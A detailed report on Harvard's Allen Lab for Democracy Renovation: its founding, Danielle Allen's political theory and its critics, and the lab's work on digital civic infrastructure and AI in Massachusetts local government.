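# The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at Harvard's Ash Center: founding, mission and work on AI

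## From the Safra Center to the Ash Center, 2015 to 2023

The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation is a research group at Harvard University that works on repairing democratic institutions and governing new technology, including artificial intelligence. It is part of the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. The political philosopher Danielle Allen has directed the lab since 2023. She started some of its work before the lab existed, at Harvard's ethics center, which she ran from 2015 to 2023.

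Allen trained as a classicist before she turned to political theory. Her *Brief Curriculum Vitae* (Allen, 2024) lists a doctorate in classics from Cambridge in 1996 and another in government from Harvard in 2001. She taught at the University of Chicago, where she became dean of humanities, and then spent eight years at the Institute for Advanced Study. In 2015 Harvard hired her as a professor of government and education and as director of the ethics center. She has also been a University Professor since 2017. She took a public service leave in 2021-22, during her run for governor of Massachusetts, and Nien-hê Hsieh of Harvard Business School was acting director.

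The ethics center was founded in 1986 and serves the whole university. It supports fellows, runs public events and promotes the teaching of ethics. It was called the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics when Allen arrived. The center added the philanthropist Lily Safra's name in the year before she died, as it recalled in *Mourning the loss of Mrs. Lily Safra*. The Edmond J. Safra Foundation was using the new name by July 19, 2022, on its page *Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard University* (2022), and the center held a celebration that September. The Ash Center has a narrower subject. It brings scholars and officials together to look for reforms to American political institutions, from Congress to the Electoral College.

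### What Allen built at the Safra Center

Allen added two large programs to the Safra Center, one for teaching and one for public policy.

The teaching program was the Design Studio for Civics and Ethics Pedagogy. It brought together projects that professors ran in different Harvard schools, for learners from kindergarten to professional school, so that the professors could share methods and apply for grants together. Among these projects, Embedded EthiCS puts ethics modules into computer science courses. The Scientific Citizenship Initiative placed science graduate students at the Massachusetts State House and at Boston community organizations. The Intercollegiate Civil Disagreement Partnership began in 2020-21 by training students at Harvard and four other colleges to lead conversations across political differences. Allen was the studio's founding director, and Meira Levinson, who works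 on ethics in education, succeeded her in 2021.

The studio also included the Democratic Knowledge Project, which writes civics courses for schools and trains teachers to use them. According to the Safra Center's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, the project grew to a staff of ten and raised over $14 million in five years. The center also reports that the project's year-long course for eighth graders received the state education department's highest rating among comprehensive resources for that grade.

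Allen's policy program, the Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative, brought researchers together with mayors, health officials and other local leaders to design policies, starting from the values each policy should serve. The think tank New America and Brown University's School of Public Health were partners.

The initiative developed its model during the Covid pandemic. In spring 2020 Allen assembled specialists in epidemiology, economics, law and philosophy, who wrote roadmaps for suppressing the disease and reopening the economy. In 2021 a task force turned federal guidance on reopening schools into a guide to who should do what. According to the Safra Center's *Annual Report 2020-2021*, the US Department of Education put the resources in its clearinghouse of best practices. The center also claims that every level of government adopted its Covid recommendations. Hsieh has said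 the same, but as co-director of the initiative he is not an independent source.

The Justice, Health and Democracy initiative seems much more likely to have begun around 2020 than in 2015. *Safra Center for Ethics Honors Outgoing Director Danielle Allen at Symposium*, a 2023 article by Tahilramani and Zhang in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, says that Allen inaugurated it in 2015, the year she took over the center. Most of the other evidence points to a later start. During the pandemic, *The Ethics of Overcoming a Pandemic*, in the Harvard Political Review, called her project the "COVID-19 Rapid Response Initiative". The center wrote in 2021 that it had "expanded" the initiative that year into a partnership with New America and Brown, building on the Covid work. The word "expanded" allows for an earlier start. But the Safra Center's *2022-2023 Annual Report*, in a farewell to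 Maggie Gates, an employee who arrived in 2015, says that she managed the initiative "in its formative stages" only after a fellowship and a period running events.

By 2022-23 the initiative had moved on to other subjects, including alternative emergency response, in which a city sends community-based services instead of police to people in crisis. *A New Crisis Intervention Model*, from Evidence for Action, describes a $550,000 study of such programs that Allen co-directs. The researchers are surveying emergency call handlers to see how their decisions affect whether the police go. Over two years they are also interviewing and observing staff and users in Oakland, Madison and Dayton. They will then use insurance claims to compare how the use of mental health and addiction services changes in Californian counties that have a program and in counties that rely on police.

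Researchers working on economic dignity looked for measures of well-being that governments could use alongside or instead of gross domestic product. In genetics, Anna Lewis and colleagues proposed in Science a stable definition of genetic ancestry so that researchers would stop conflating it with race. Work on responsible technology produced white papers on subjects from blockchain to generative AI and led to the research network that the Allen Lab now runs.

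According to Allen's CV, she doubled the center's annual budget from $3 million to $6 million and closed a structural deficit. The CV lists 21 full-time-equivalent staff, 90 affiliated faculty and 50 fellows a year. The staff figure is close to that in the 2022-23 annual report, which names 20 people, including Allen. The report gives higher figures for the other two groups, with 79 fellows and 120 faculty affiliates, although Allen's own letter in the same report gives 90 affiliates. Her count of 50 fellows may leave out undergraduates, since the report's 79 cover "all academic levels". New grants in her last year came to nearly $5 million for the Design Studio and nearly $1 million for the Justice, Health and Democracy initiative.

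### The change of 2023

Allen seems to have known by January 2023 that she was leaving as director. In her CV from that month, Allen (2023), *Brief Curriculum Vitae*, one entry gave 2023 as the end of her term, while she left her other current posts open-ended. She listed no Kennedy School post and no lab. She was already using the phrase "democracy renovation" to describe the purpose of Partners In Democracy, a nonprofit she had founded in 2022. By this she meant repairing institutions and civic culture together so that citizens have a real share of power.

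Early in 2023 Allen launched GETTING-Plurality, a research network on how to govern new technology and how to use it in governing. The Edmond J. Safra Foundation reported the launch on April 3 in *News of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics*. On April 26 Harvard held a symposium in her honor. Lawrence Bacow, the university's president, gave the welcome, and panels discussed the Design Studio and the Justice, Health and Democracy initiative. Allen told the audience that people kept asking where she was going. "I'm not going anywhere," she said, meaning that she would stay at Harvard.

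Eric Beerbohm, a political theorist who had run the center's graduate fellowships for seven years, succeeded Allen on July 1. The Harvard Gazette reported in *Beerbohm appointed director of Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics* that Allen would continue as a University Professor, but it did not mention the Kennedy School or a lab.

Allen's January 2024 CV has two new entries, a professorship at the Kennedy School and the directorship of the Allen Lab, both dated 2023 with no month. The lab's name was in public use by early November, when The Harvard Crimson used it in a report on a talk she gave to retired learners. The newspaper's correction to that report is dated November 7.

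The lab may have had an earlier name. The Safra Center's biography *Danielle Allen*, which describes her 2023 book as forthcoming, mentions a "Democracy Renovation Project" at the Ash Center. A nearly identical biography from the Harvard Graduate School of Education mentions the "Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation" instead. The most likely explanation is that the project became the lab.

Searches found no public explanation of why Allen moved the work to the Ash Center, and no dated founding announcement. Her CV lists no founding gift. The closest thing to an explanation is in her Harvard Graduate School of Education biography, according to which she took the idea of a lab from the natural sciences so that research in the humanities and social sciences would have more effect. That might explain why she wanted a lab, but not why it is at the Kennedy School.

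Some biographies still listed Allen as director of the Safra Center after her term ended. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences profile *Danielle Allen* named her as director of both the Safra Center and the lab in December 2024, and a 2026 author note in the academy's journal Daedalus repeats the Safra title. The Safra Center itself gives her term as 2015 to 2023, and Beerbohm signed the next annual report as director.

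### What moved and what did not

GETTING-Plurality is the only Safra project that clearly moved to the Ash Center. The Design Studio and the Civil Disagreement Partnership stayed at the Safra Center. Under Beerbohm, the Design Studio helped design a new fellowship for the tutors and proctors who live alongside Harvard's undergraduates.

The civic education work left the Safra Center but did not move to the lab. During 2023-24 the Democratic Knowledge Project split in two. Its research and design work became DKP Learn, at the Graduate School of Education. A new nonprofit, DKP Launch, took over helping schools use the eighth-grade course, with money from the One8 Foundation. Allen directs both DKP Learn and the lab, according to Harvard University's page *Danielle Allen*. DKP Learn's recent plans include civics for the first years of school, teacher training, and a pilot in which five Philadelphia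 schools design and test their own lessons.

The Safra Center announced in its 2023-24 report that this was the Justice, Health and Democracy initiative's final year as "a unified entity" and that its projects would continue at other institutions, which it did not name. The education school's biography of Allen lists the initiative and the Democratic Knowledge Project as still at the Safra Center, so it is wrong about both.

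In January 2026, Evidence for Action still listed the emergency response study as in progress, with Columbia University among the partners and no mention of the Allen Lab. The Government Performance Lab's *Driving Government Performance* describes a training week for heads of alternative response programs where Allen, appearing as director of the Allen Lab, discussed how alternative response could strengthen democracy. That one conversation is not enough reason to call the study a lab project. Lewis, who led the work on genetic ancestry, is now a research scientist at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School.

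So the lab inherited one strand of the initiative, responsible technology, and that strand came by way of GETTING-Plurality.

### GETTING-Plurality from launch to 2026

The network's full name at its launch was Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. The name covers two jobs, working out how a democracy should control new technology and finding ways for technology to improve how a democracy governs. "Plurality" is the view that technology should support many different human intelligences and communities instead of aiming at one central, autonomous intelligence.

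In *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, the Safra Center named four areas of work:

- the ethics and governance of generative foundation models, the large AI models on which products such as chatbots run
- digital tools for shared ownership and governance
- strategies for government agencies and global regulators, both to use technology and to regulate it
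- new forms of public deliberation

Allen led the network. Its advisers and fellows included Shlomit Wagman, the political scientist Allison Stanger, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the economist Glen Weyl. The network started with nine outside partners, including Microsoft Research, the Plurality Institute, the Collective Intelligence Project and RadicalxChange, which Weyl founded.

The date when the network moved to the Ash Center is uncertain. In June 2023 it was still part of the Safra Center's technology work. The Ash Center's page *Allen Lab: Technology & Democracy* lists Stanger as a senior fellow of the lab and co-director of the network from February 2024 to January 2026, which suggests that the network had moved by early 2024.

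The aims have hardly changed, apart from one small edit. At the launch, the Safra Center referred to the plural nature "of human and (possibly) artificial intelligence", whereas the Ash Center now refers only to "the plural nature of human intelligence". Neither center has explained the change, which may only have been meant to tidy the wording.

The network's membership has spread well beyond Harvard since the launch, when the center spoke of bringing together researchers "across Harvard University". By November 2026 it had 27 members, not counting its leaders and three graduate students. Most of the 27 had their main post elsewhere, including the philosopher Seth Lazar at the Australian National University and Jonas Kgomo, founder of the Equiano Institute. Schneier, Weyl and Wagman were still members. The leaders were Allen, Stanger (whose listed term had ended) and Sarah Hubbard, the lab's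 associate director for technology and democracy. The six alumni included Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Zoë Hitzig, who works at OpenAI.

Several current members work for technology companies. Weyl and Nick Pyati are at Microsoft, Manon Revel is at Meta and Eliza Oak is at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Microsoft Research was a benefactor of the Safra Center in 2022-23 and a partner of the network. The lab presents these ties as a strength because it wants philosophers and technologists to work on the same projects, but they also mean that some of the people advising on how to govern the industry are paid by it.

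## What "democracy renovation" means

In 2026 the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation described its mission as renovating constitutional democracy for a "large, complex, digitally powered society" so that people can flourish. Its work assumes that democracy is a standard for designing and judging all public policy, not a separate policy area like housing or trade. It also assumes that political institutions and civic culture strengthen or weaken each other, so reformers have to repair both together.

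Allen's *Setting the 2025-26 Agenda for the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* (September 2025) gives two examples of policies that meet the democratic standard. Utah's Digital Choice Act gives people ownership of their data on digital platforms and requires companies to make it portable. Allen likes the law because it moves power from companies to users, whereas an economist might like it because it helps competition. In Maryland's ENOUGH Initiative, parents, schools, health providers and safety officials sit on local councils and plan for the area's children, instead of receiving a plan from the state. A Republican governor signed the Utah law and a Democrat launched the Maryland program. Allen chose both because of how they share power and gave no results for either.

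### The cycle between institutions and civic culture

The lab's account of institutions and culture comes from an earlier project, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' commission on democratic citizenship. Allen co-chaired it from 2018 with Stephen Heintz of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and Eric Liu of Citizen University, a nonprofit. The commission held fifty listening sessions, with groups that included Naval Academy midshipmen, Cambodian refugees and people who had never voted. In *Our Common Purpose*, their introduction to the Summer 2026 issue of Daedalus, Allen, Heintz and Liu (2026) credit the central idea to a man in Ellsworth, Maine, who told them, "The worse the system's working, the less effort people are going to put into ..."

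Allen's own history can illustrate the cycle. After her cousin Michael died in a homicide in 2009, she worked on criminal justice reform. In her newsletter, The Renovator, she recalls that even proposals with support in both parties could hardly move through Congress, and that a 2013 poll put approval of Congress at 9 percent. If the people who wanted those bills decide that writing to a representative or joining a campaign is a waste of time, the local groups they would have joined shrink, and fewer people get practice in bargaining with neighbors they disagree with. Politicians then hear less from people who would accept a compromise and more from people who would punish one, which makes the next bill harder to pass and leads more people to give up.

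The commission wanted to reverse this cycle. If Congress passed a bill that people had worked for, more of them would think taking part was worthwhile, and they would get better at compromise by practicing it.

This is plausible, but listening sessions can only show how people feel about their institutions, not what causes what. Voting doesn't fit the cycle well. About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020, the highest turnout in more than a century, even though Congress was unpopular. Anger can raise turnout as well as lower it. The cycle may better describe slower kinds of participation, such as belonging to a local association.

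### Why political equality is part of justice

Allen calls her 2023 book, *Justice by Means of Democracy*, the theoretical foundation of her work on renovation. Much of it is an argument with John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped modern liberal philosophy. Rawls put basic liberties first, including free speech, freedom of conscience and the vote. He allowed social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, a rule he called the difference principle.

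In *Justice by Means of Democracy*, Allen (2023) writes that policymakers applied the difference principle to money and combined it with the economists' goal of growth. They sought to grow the economy and then redistribute some of the gains. She thinks Brexit and the election of Donald Trump surprised them because few of them had asked who held power. She names the Harvard Kennedy School, where her lab is now, as one source of this way of thinking.

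She also criticizes Rawls himself. Since the early nineteenth century, liberals have distinguished negative liberties, such as freedom of religion and the right to own property, from positive liberties, which are rights to take part in government. Rawls said he gave both equal weight. But in a society too poor or unstable to secure every liberty at once, he was willing to reduce political liberty, though never liberty of conscience. In his revised edition he called the liberties to secure first the "more central ones". Allen takes his refusal to give up liberty of conscience, even in bad conditions, as showing that he valued it more than political liberty.

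Her case for treating the two kinds of liberty as equals goes as follows:

1. Justice consists of the social arrangements that people need in order to flourish.
2. People flourish in different ways, but they all need to direct their own lives.
3. Nobody does this alone, because laws, customs and the rules of organizations limit everyone.
4. A person is therefore fully self-directing only with a real and equal chance to help make those rules.
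5. Democracy is the only form of government that gives everyone this chance.
6. Full justice therefore requires democracy, and political rights deserve the same protection as freedom of conscience.

If this is right, having a say is part of a free life as well as a way to protect it. Allen would say that people whose ruler governs well and respects every private freedom still lack something important, though someone who valued the vote only as protection might disagree. She borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit about Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband lets her do almost anything she likes, but he could stop her at any time. Pettit calls this power "reserve control", and it makes Nora dominated even if her husband never uses it.

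Political equality in Allen's sense also requires much more than the vote. Citizens need freedom from domination and equal access to the instruments of government. Officials should draw on the knowledge of ordinary people as well as experts. Losses from political decisions should circulate, so that the same group does not keep losing while everyone else gains. People with a grievance need a way to get redress. Citizens also own their political institutions in common, which for Allen rules out private prisons and armies of contractors. She presents these as a "starter set", not a full definition.

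### Difference without domination

Allen then addresses a problem that her own commitments create. If a society protects freedom of association and contract, people will marry, befriend and hire others like themselves, and distinct groups will form. Even without hostility, members pass jobs and money to one another, and in time one group may control another. So protecting one set of liberties can destroy the equality that the other set depends on.

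Her solution is a principle she calls "difference without domination", under which policymakers should look for lasting differences between groups and change the rules if those differences come from domination or support it. Hierarchy is acceptable when it is legitimate, and difference itself is a good result of freedom. Her main example of failure is racial segregation in the United States. Defenders of segregation appealed to freedom of association. Rawls could answer that segregation did not protect that freedom equally, since it stopped Black Americans from associating as they chose. Allen agrees, but adds that segregation would have been unjust anyway because it shut Black Americans out of political power.

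In social policy, the principle leads her to what she calls a connected society, where people keep close ties to their own group but also have many ties across lines of race, class and religion. She wants planners to review housing, transport, zoning and school districts with this in mind. In economic policy, she asks whether inequality leaves citizens unable to act as equals in politics. The usual reading of the difference principle would count a benefit as an improvement if it raised the incomes of the poorest people, even if it also made them dependent in a way that weakened them politically. Allen would look for another way to meet the same need.

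Allen calls the whole theory power-sharing liberalism. It is a form of liberalism because it keeps individual rights, and Allen distinguishes it from systems like Lebanon's, where religious groups share power as groups. Unlike theories that put private rights first, it gives the right to take part in politics equal standing. It also differs from theories that put redistribution first, because it treats money mainly as one source of power among several.

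### What the critics say

Hayward (2023), in a review that shares the title of Allen's book *Justice by Means of Democracy*, suggests that not everyone needs politics to flourish. She describes relatives who find politics so stressful that taking part holds them back, and says other people do best when they turn to art or religion. She does not know how to choose between rival views of the good life, but grants that the real problem may be that politics is hostile enough to harm people. If so, she thinks Allen's theory would be a good guide.

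The book partly answers this by arguing that people who avoid politics still live under its rules, and that political equality helps secure the conditions for whatever else they care about. That is a good reason to give everyone an equal chance of influence, but a weaker reason to think that using that chance is part of everyone's good. In another review that shares the book's title, *Justice by Means of Democracy*, Davenport (2024) says that many citizens may want to hand most of their share of power to others, and asks whether that is acceptable as long as it does not let one group dominate another.

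Allen also holds that democratic means are the only way for people to work out what flourishing is. In *Justice by Association*, a review for The Dispatch, Inazu (2023) worries about what happens when a democracy reaches a cruel answer, such as euthanasia for people with depression. Allen can reply that no vote may override basic liberties. But as Inazu points out, democracies have sometimes decided that vulnerable people were not fully human, and basic liberties do not protect people whom the majority excludes from them.

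Several reviewers worry about freedom of association. Inazu thinks Allen plays down how much force the state has used against private groups. For example, the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Jaycees, a men's civic organization, had to admit women as full members. Inazu would limit freedom of association only where a group has a near-monopoly, and would otherwise have the state help members who want to leave. Law & Liberty's *A Gospel of Egalitarianism* goes further, claiming Allen would give up free association, or even free speech, wherever ending discrimination requires it. This overstates her position. In the book, neither kind of liberty automatically takes priority, and people should look for a way to protect both before they consider a trade-off. But she offers no rule for cases where they can't find one, and leaves those to judgment at the time. The reviewer asks about state limits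 on abortion, which could count as a majority governing itself or as an attack on private freedom.

Front Porch Republic's *Liberalism, Postliberalism, and Localism* (2023) objects to the role Allen gives experts. Allen writes that ties to family and friends mostly take care of themselves, but that people must learn to form ties with those who are different, and she looks to academic research, including management studies, for ways to teach this. The reviewer doubts that close ties survive so easily in a liberal society, and thinks that experts end up as the people's tutors again. Allen wants to combine expert and ordinary knowledge to prevent this, but the objection still has some force against a Harvard lab that develops frameworks and trains future leaders.

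A review in the Michigan Law Review, *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, accepts most of the theory but not Allen's reliance on healthy legislatures. The reviewer would give the main job to regulatory agencies, arguing that many of her principles already shape how they work. Davenport, for his part, wants more definite principles for distributing wealth and finds her immigration plan inadequate. She would let civil society groups sponsor newcomers, and he fears that the richest groups would bring in more of their own people.

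Allen does not seem to have answered these objections one by one. Her short essay *Feeling Seen*, published in the journal Polity in October 2023, is a warm response to people who had written about her work, but it predates the reviews by Hayward and Davenport. She has not changed her position on legislatures. In an April 2026 podcast, Democracy Works' *The Declaration of Independence and democracy renovation*, she argued that Congress should set the country's direction because its decisions come out of negotiation, while presidents keep reversing one another. She also said that Congress had abandoned its role, much the same worry that the Michigan reviewer had.

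### Why "renovation"

Allen does not appear to have explained why she prefers "renovation" to "defense" or "revolution", but her reasons are fairly easy to infer. In The Renovator, she writes that American institutions have failed to solve the country's problems "for a long time", so defending them as they are would mean defending that failure.

Her argument against revolution is partly historical. In the Democracy Works interview, she said that Britain and its American colonies both faced an executive with too much power in the eighteenth century. The colonies fought a revolution and wrote a constitution, while Britain spent fifty years fighting corruption and widening the vote. She thinks Britain did the better job of restraining its executive. The comparison makes Britain look better than it should, because she compared American presidents with King Charles, although the prime minister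 runs the British government. But it shows that she trusts slow reform. In philosophy, she likewise wants to rebuild liberalism, while some of its other critics want to discard it.

Allen divides renovation into work on civic culture, institutions and public policy. The cultural work is mostly civic education. For institutions, she favors a larger House of Representatives, limits on campaign money, and presidential electors divided in proportion to each state's vote. Future Hindsight's *Power Sharing Liberalism* (2024), an interview with her, adds open primaries and ranked-choice voting. Her policy ideas include mixed-income housing and better transport between rural areas and cities. Many of these proposals predate the "renovation" label and have supporters who do not share her theory. For example, Patrick Deneen, a leading critic of liberalism, also wants a larger House.

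### What came of *Our Common Purpose*

The fullest list of reforms is in the commission's report, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Our Common Purpose* (2020). The commission's 35 members agreed unanimously on 31 recommendations. In AshCast's *Our Common Purpose*, a recording of an event about the report, the host explains that the recommendations fall under six strategies, including political equality, responsive government and civic responsibility. The commission called for "significant progress" by 2026, the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence, but it is hard to say exactly what would have met that target.

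The Summer 2026 issue of *Daedalus*, *How Do We Renovate American Democracy at the 250th?*, which Allen, Heintz and Liu edited, returns to the subject. One of its essays, *Reimagining Democratic Institutions for a New American Century* (Jefferson, 2026), reviews progress on a larger House, term limits for Supreme Court justices and ranked-choice voting. Jefferson finds that all three would achieve more if congressional districts elected several members each. The reforms have had little success at the national level so far. The House still has 435 voting members, and justices still serve for life.

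Allen is more positive about the states and cities. In The Renovator, she credits the wider renovation movement with ranked-choice voting in New York City, Maine and Alaska, independent redistricting commissions in several states, and campaign finance reforms. Not all of these changes resulted from the report. Maine's voters adopted ranked-choice voting in 2016 and New York City's in 2019, before the commission had published anything. Alaska's vote came afterwards, in November 2020.

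Allen told Democracy Works in April 2026 that there had been "a lot of really good forward progress" on the 31 recommendations, mainly at the grassroots. Her example was a fifth grader in Philadelphia who had helped write a play to teach kindergartners about the Constitution. She found this progress hard to reconcile with the chaos in Washington. She also acknowledged that the report had left out technology entirely. She said the states used to have bargaining power because the federal government depended on them for data and help with enforcement. She thinks they have lost much of that power now that companies such as Palantir can combine data from many sources for federal agencies.

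### How the mission statement changed

An older version of the lab's mission survives in a directory of civic technology projects, the Civic Tech Field Guide (2025), which added it in March 2025. At that time the lab aimed to strengthen institutions, build trust between people and in information, and reduce "hyper-partisan affective polarization", meaning the dislike that supporters of one party feel for those of the other. It had four workstreams:

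- a new political economy, based on power-sharing liberalism
- technology and democracy, including AI governance
- civic education policy
- "governance mechanisms", for policy problems that had stalled because democracy was not working, with *Our Common Purpose* as the basis

The 2026 mission of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation no longer mentions trust or polarization, and instead describes a cycle between unresponsive institutions and people who disengage. This changes the diagnosis as well as the wording, because citizens might overcome mutual dislike between parties by talking to each other, but an institution that ignores them has to change its own rules. The new text is also closer to Allen's book, since it makes human flourishing the purpose of democracy and presents power-sharing liberalism as part of the basis for all the lab's work, not only its economics.

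The four workstreams are also gone, and the lab now arranges its record under public policy, new ideas and leaders, digital civic infrastructure, and civic culture. Digital civic infrastructure means the tools and rules through which government informs, hears and serves residents, including a tool for making town budgets easier to follow. AI comes up under public policy, where the lab claims to have produced "first-of-their-kind frameworks", and again in its work on open meeting law. *Our Common Purpose* no longer appears. These headings sort past results and may not match how the lab divides its current work. The loss of "governance mechanisms" therefore does not prove that the lab has dropped electoral reform, which Allen still lists among its subjects on her own website.

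## Staff, fellows and how a project runs

The Allen Lab has a small permanent staff. In December 2026, the Ash Center's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* page listed four people: Allen, senior lab director Darshan Goux, associate director for technology and democracy Sarah Hubbard, and coordinator Ryan Pell.

Hubbard has worked at Apple, at Microsoft and in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and has held fellowships at the Kennedy School and the Safra Center. Her job covers the lab's research on technology, including AI. She helps lead the GETTING-Plurality network and co-wrote the three main papers from the lab's project on local government in Massachusetts.

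Students do much of the research, which may explain how such a small staff publishes so much. The lab lists nine researchers from Harvard's schools, six of them undergraduates. One of the undergraduates, Summer Sun, is the second author of the lab's survey of Massachusetts towns. Kenneth Woodland of the Kennedy School and Rishab Ramamurthy of Harvard Law School worked with Hubbard to draft the lab's proposals on open meetings.

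### The fellowships

In 2026-27 the lab had nine policy fellows, two research fellows and one non-resident policy fellow. Its list of current fellows also included four people whose titles were for 2025-26. Most fellowships seem to last one academic year, though Shlomit Wagman's ran from 2023 to 2025. The title "non-resident" implies that the lab expects its other fellows to spend time at Harvard, but it is unclear how much.

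Searches found no pay figure for any of these posts. In the Ash Center's separate Reimagining Democracy fellowships, postdoctoral fellows receive $65,000 a year, according to *Reimagining Democracy Postdoctoral Fellowships*, and visiting fellows have to be in Cambridge. Those terms may not apply to the lab.

For 2025-26 the lab also advertised a joint post with the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, another Harvard research center. In its call for the *BKC-Allen Lab Fellowship*, the center sought someone interested in technology, policy and ethics who would split their time between the lab's research and the center's projects.

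Fellows do not seem to have a standard assignment. Allison Stanger, a senior fellow until January 2026, testified to Congress on democracy and large technology companies, and the lab counts that testimony among its results. Hillary Lehr, a policy fellow for 2025-26, wrote a field report in late October 2026 on AI in the midterm elections, covering campaigns' use of AI, the policy issues, and voters' use of language models. Tyler Fisher, from the same year's group, argued that cities should write citizens' assemblies and participatory budgeting into their charters.

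Beth Simone Noveck, a policy fellow for 2026-27, has a much longer record outside the lab. She is a professor at Northeastern University, where she directs the Burnes Center for Social Change, according to her site Reboot Democracy. In a New York Times essay that the lab publicized, she argued for giving every public servant the support of AI. The lab also promotes a free course, hosted on her site, on using AI to consult the public. Her fellowship looks more like an added connection than a new job. Joshua Tan is a policy fellow for the same year, but as of early December, none of the lab's recent publications carried his name.

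### The survey of Massachusetts towns

The lab's work on digital civic infrastructure in Massachusetts is the clearest example of its research leading to a tool and proposals for new law. In October 2025 Hubbard and Cynthia Garcia, a Harvard College researcher, published the Ash Center's *A Framework for Digital Civic Infrastructure*. The framework sorts digital tools by whether they help residents connect with one another and with officials, learn what is going on, or act on it. New_Public, an outside organization, had devised this scheme, and Allen's nonprofit Partners In Democracy had extended it.

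On October 16 the lab and Harvard's Bloomberg Center for Cities held a workshop for technologists, researchers and officials. By then the lab had been collecting data for five months. The results came out in August 2026 in *The Landscape of Digital Civic Infrastructure in Massachusetts* (Hubbard, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes how local governments use technology.

The researchers did two things. They checked what 58 of the state's 351 municipalities offered online, from budgets and minutes to ways of reporting a pothole. They also interviewed 32 local and state leaders over Zoom, for between half an hour and an hour each. Among the 58 municipalities they found that:

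- All had a Facebook group run by residents, and 97 percent had an official Facebook page.
- 98 percent took payments online, but over 83 percent published their budgets as PDFs, typically large spreadsheets that are hard to read.
- Over 86 percent posted recordings of their meetings, but fewer than half let residents take part remotely.
- One company, CivicPlus, powered 85 percent of the websites.
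- 78 percent listed technical staff, and smaller places were less likely to have any.
- Three had an AI chatbot to answer residents' questions.

The study covers about a sixth of the state's municipalities, so the lab overstates its scope by calling it the first comprehensive analysis of its kind. Hubbard and colleagues call the work exploratory and say they did not choose the places at random, so the percentages for these 58 municipalities may not hold for the rest. The leaders they interviewed had volunteered and may care more about technology than most. The researchers recorded whether a tool existed, not how many people used it.

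They divide representative government into three connected parts, which they call the "spinal cord of democracy": people express their views, officials turn those views into decisions, and government carries the decisions out. Their most interesting finding is that towns had plenty of tools for the first and last parts but few for the middle one. One official pointed to stacks of paperwork on the desk. Some town managers had started using ChatGPT on their own to summarize documents and draft emails.

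Whether better tools would bring more people into local politics is less clear. Turnout at town meetings is very low. In each of six towns that the League of Women Voters studied, median turnout over twenty years was below 6 percent of registered voters. Hubbard and colleagues also cite research from Michigan linking better broadband to higher voter turnout among city residents and lower turnout among rural ones. They did not test for any such effect in Massachusetts.

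### Open Book

Open Book is the lab's alternative to the budget PDFs. It probably grew out of the work of Austin Cyganiewicz, a town manager whom Hubbard and colleagues profile. When he managed Rutland, departments started their budgets on paper forms and mailed them to his office. He looked at commercial budget software, but it cost too much for a small town, and some companies sold individual functions only in bundles.

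So Cyganiewicz used AI tools to build his own budget portals, first for Rutland and then for Sutton, where he now works, and made the code public. Rutland's residents can look up revenue and spending, a five-year forecast and a comparison with similar nearby towns. Sutton calls its site OpenBook Sutton. By mid-September 2026 the lab was offering Open Book on the Ash Center's *Digital Civic Infrastructure* page as free software for towns to own and run.

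Rutland and Sutton show that a small town can have a portal like this for almost nothing. But the same manager built both portals, so they are not evidence that the lab's version has spread. An incomplete search found no other town using it.

Upkeep could be an obstacle. A town that drops a vendor saves the subscription fee, but someone on its staff then has to update the software every year, and small towns are the least likely to have someone who can do this. Sharing staff may help. Eight municipalities north of Boston already share technical systems and support, and the official who manages many of the systems estimates that each member saves about 25 percent.

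### The Open Meeting Law

The survey also led the lab to a legal problem. Under the Massachusetts Open Meeting Law, a public board has to announce its meetings at least 48 hours ahead, and a quorum of its members cannot discuss its business outside them, including on social media. Members can break the law without talking to each other if their separate posts together express the position of a quorum. The lab's guide warns local officials that even liking a colleague's post can be a violation. Many of the officials in the survey therefore stayed out of the Facebook groups that residents used.

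*Massachusetts Open Meeting Law Policy Brief* (Woodland, Ramamurthy and Hubbard, 2026) makes 17 recommendations, most of them for the state attorney general and the Legislature. The recommendations would let a board member post about public business as long as no colleague replies, and let the attorney general excuse members who tried in good faith to follow the law.

However, a majority of a board could then announce their positions online before a meeting, and residents might arrive to find the matter already decided. The posts would at least be public, unlike a private email chain. But the law is partly meant to let people hear how their representatives reach a decision, and separate posts would not do that.

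The brief also covers remote meetings, which the state first allowed as a pandemic measure. Woodland and colleagues want the Legislature to make the permission permanent, pay for equipment, and require boards that meet remotely to take public comments. They say the temporary rules end on June 30, 2028, which appears to be a mistake. *The Open Meeting Law*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, and the lab's own guide both give June 30, 2027.

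The lab would let each board decide whether to hold hybrid meetings, which people can attend in person or remotely. Other groups want to go further. The New England First Amendment Coalition (NEFAC) supports a separate bill that would require hybrid meetings.

#### What the proposals say about AI

Some towns, including Belchertown in western Massachusetts, already use AI to transcribe meetings and write the minutes. Woodland and colleagues found only one ruling from the attorney general's open government division that touched on AI, and only tangentially. Officials therefore cannot be sure whether AI-written minutes satisfy the law or how carefully a person has to check them. If a model adds a vote that never happened or leaves out a topic, the board could be in violation.

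The brief mostly asks the attorney general to answer these questions. In the meantime, it advises towns to write their own AI policies and to add human oversight wherever the law sets strict requirements. It also asks the state for guidance on buying AI tools and for a forum where towns can share what they learn.

The lab takes a firmer position on public comments. California has been debating limits on AI in public comment because automated messages could crowd out residents. Woodland and colleagues want Massachusetts to specify that any duty to let the public participate does not extend to AI systems, robots or other nonhuman entities. A board could then turn away a bot, but the wording would not settle how to treat a resident who personally submits a comment written by AI, or an organizer who helps thousands of people do so. The brief leaves the handling of AI-generated comments to the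 attorney general.

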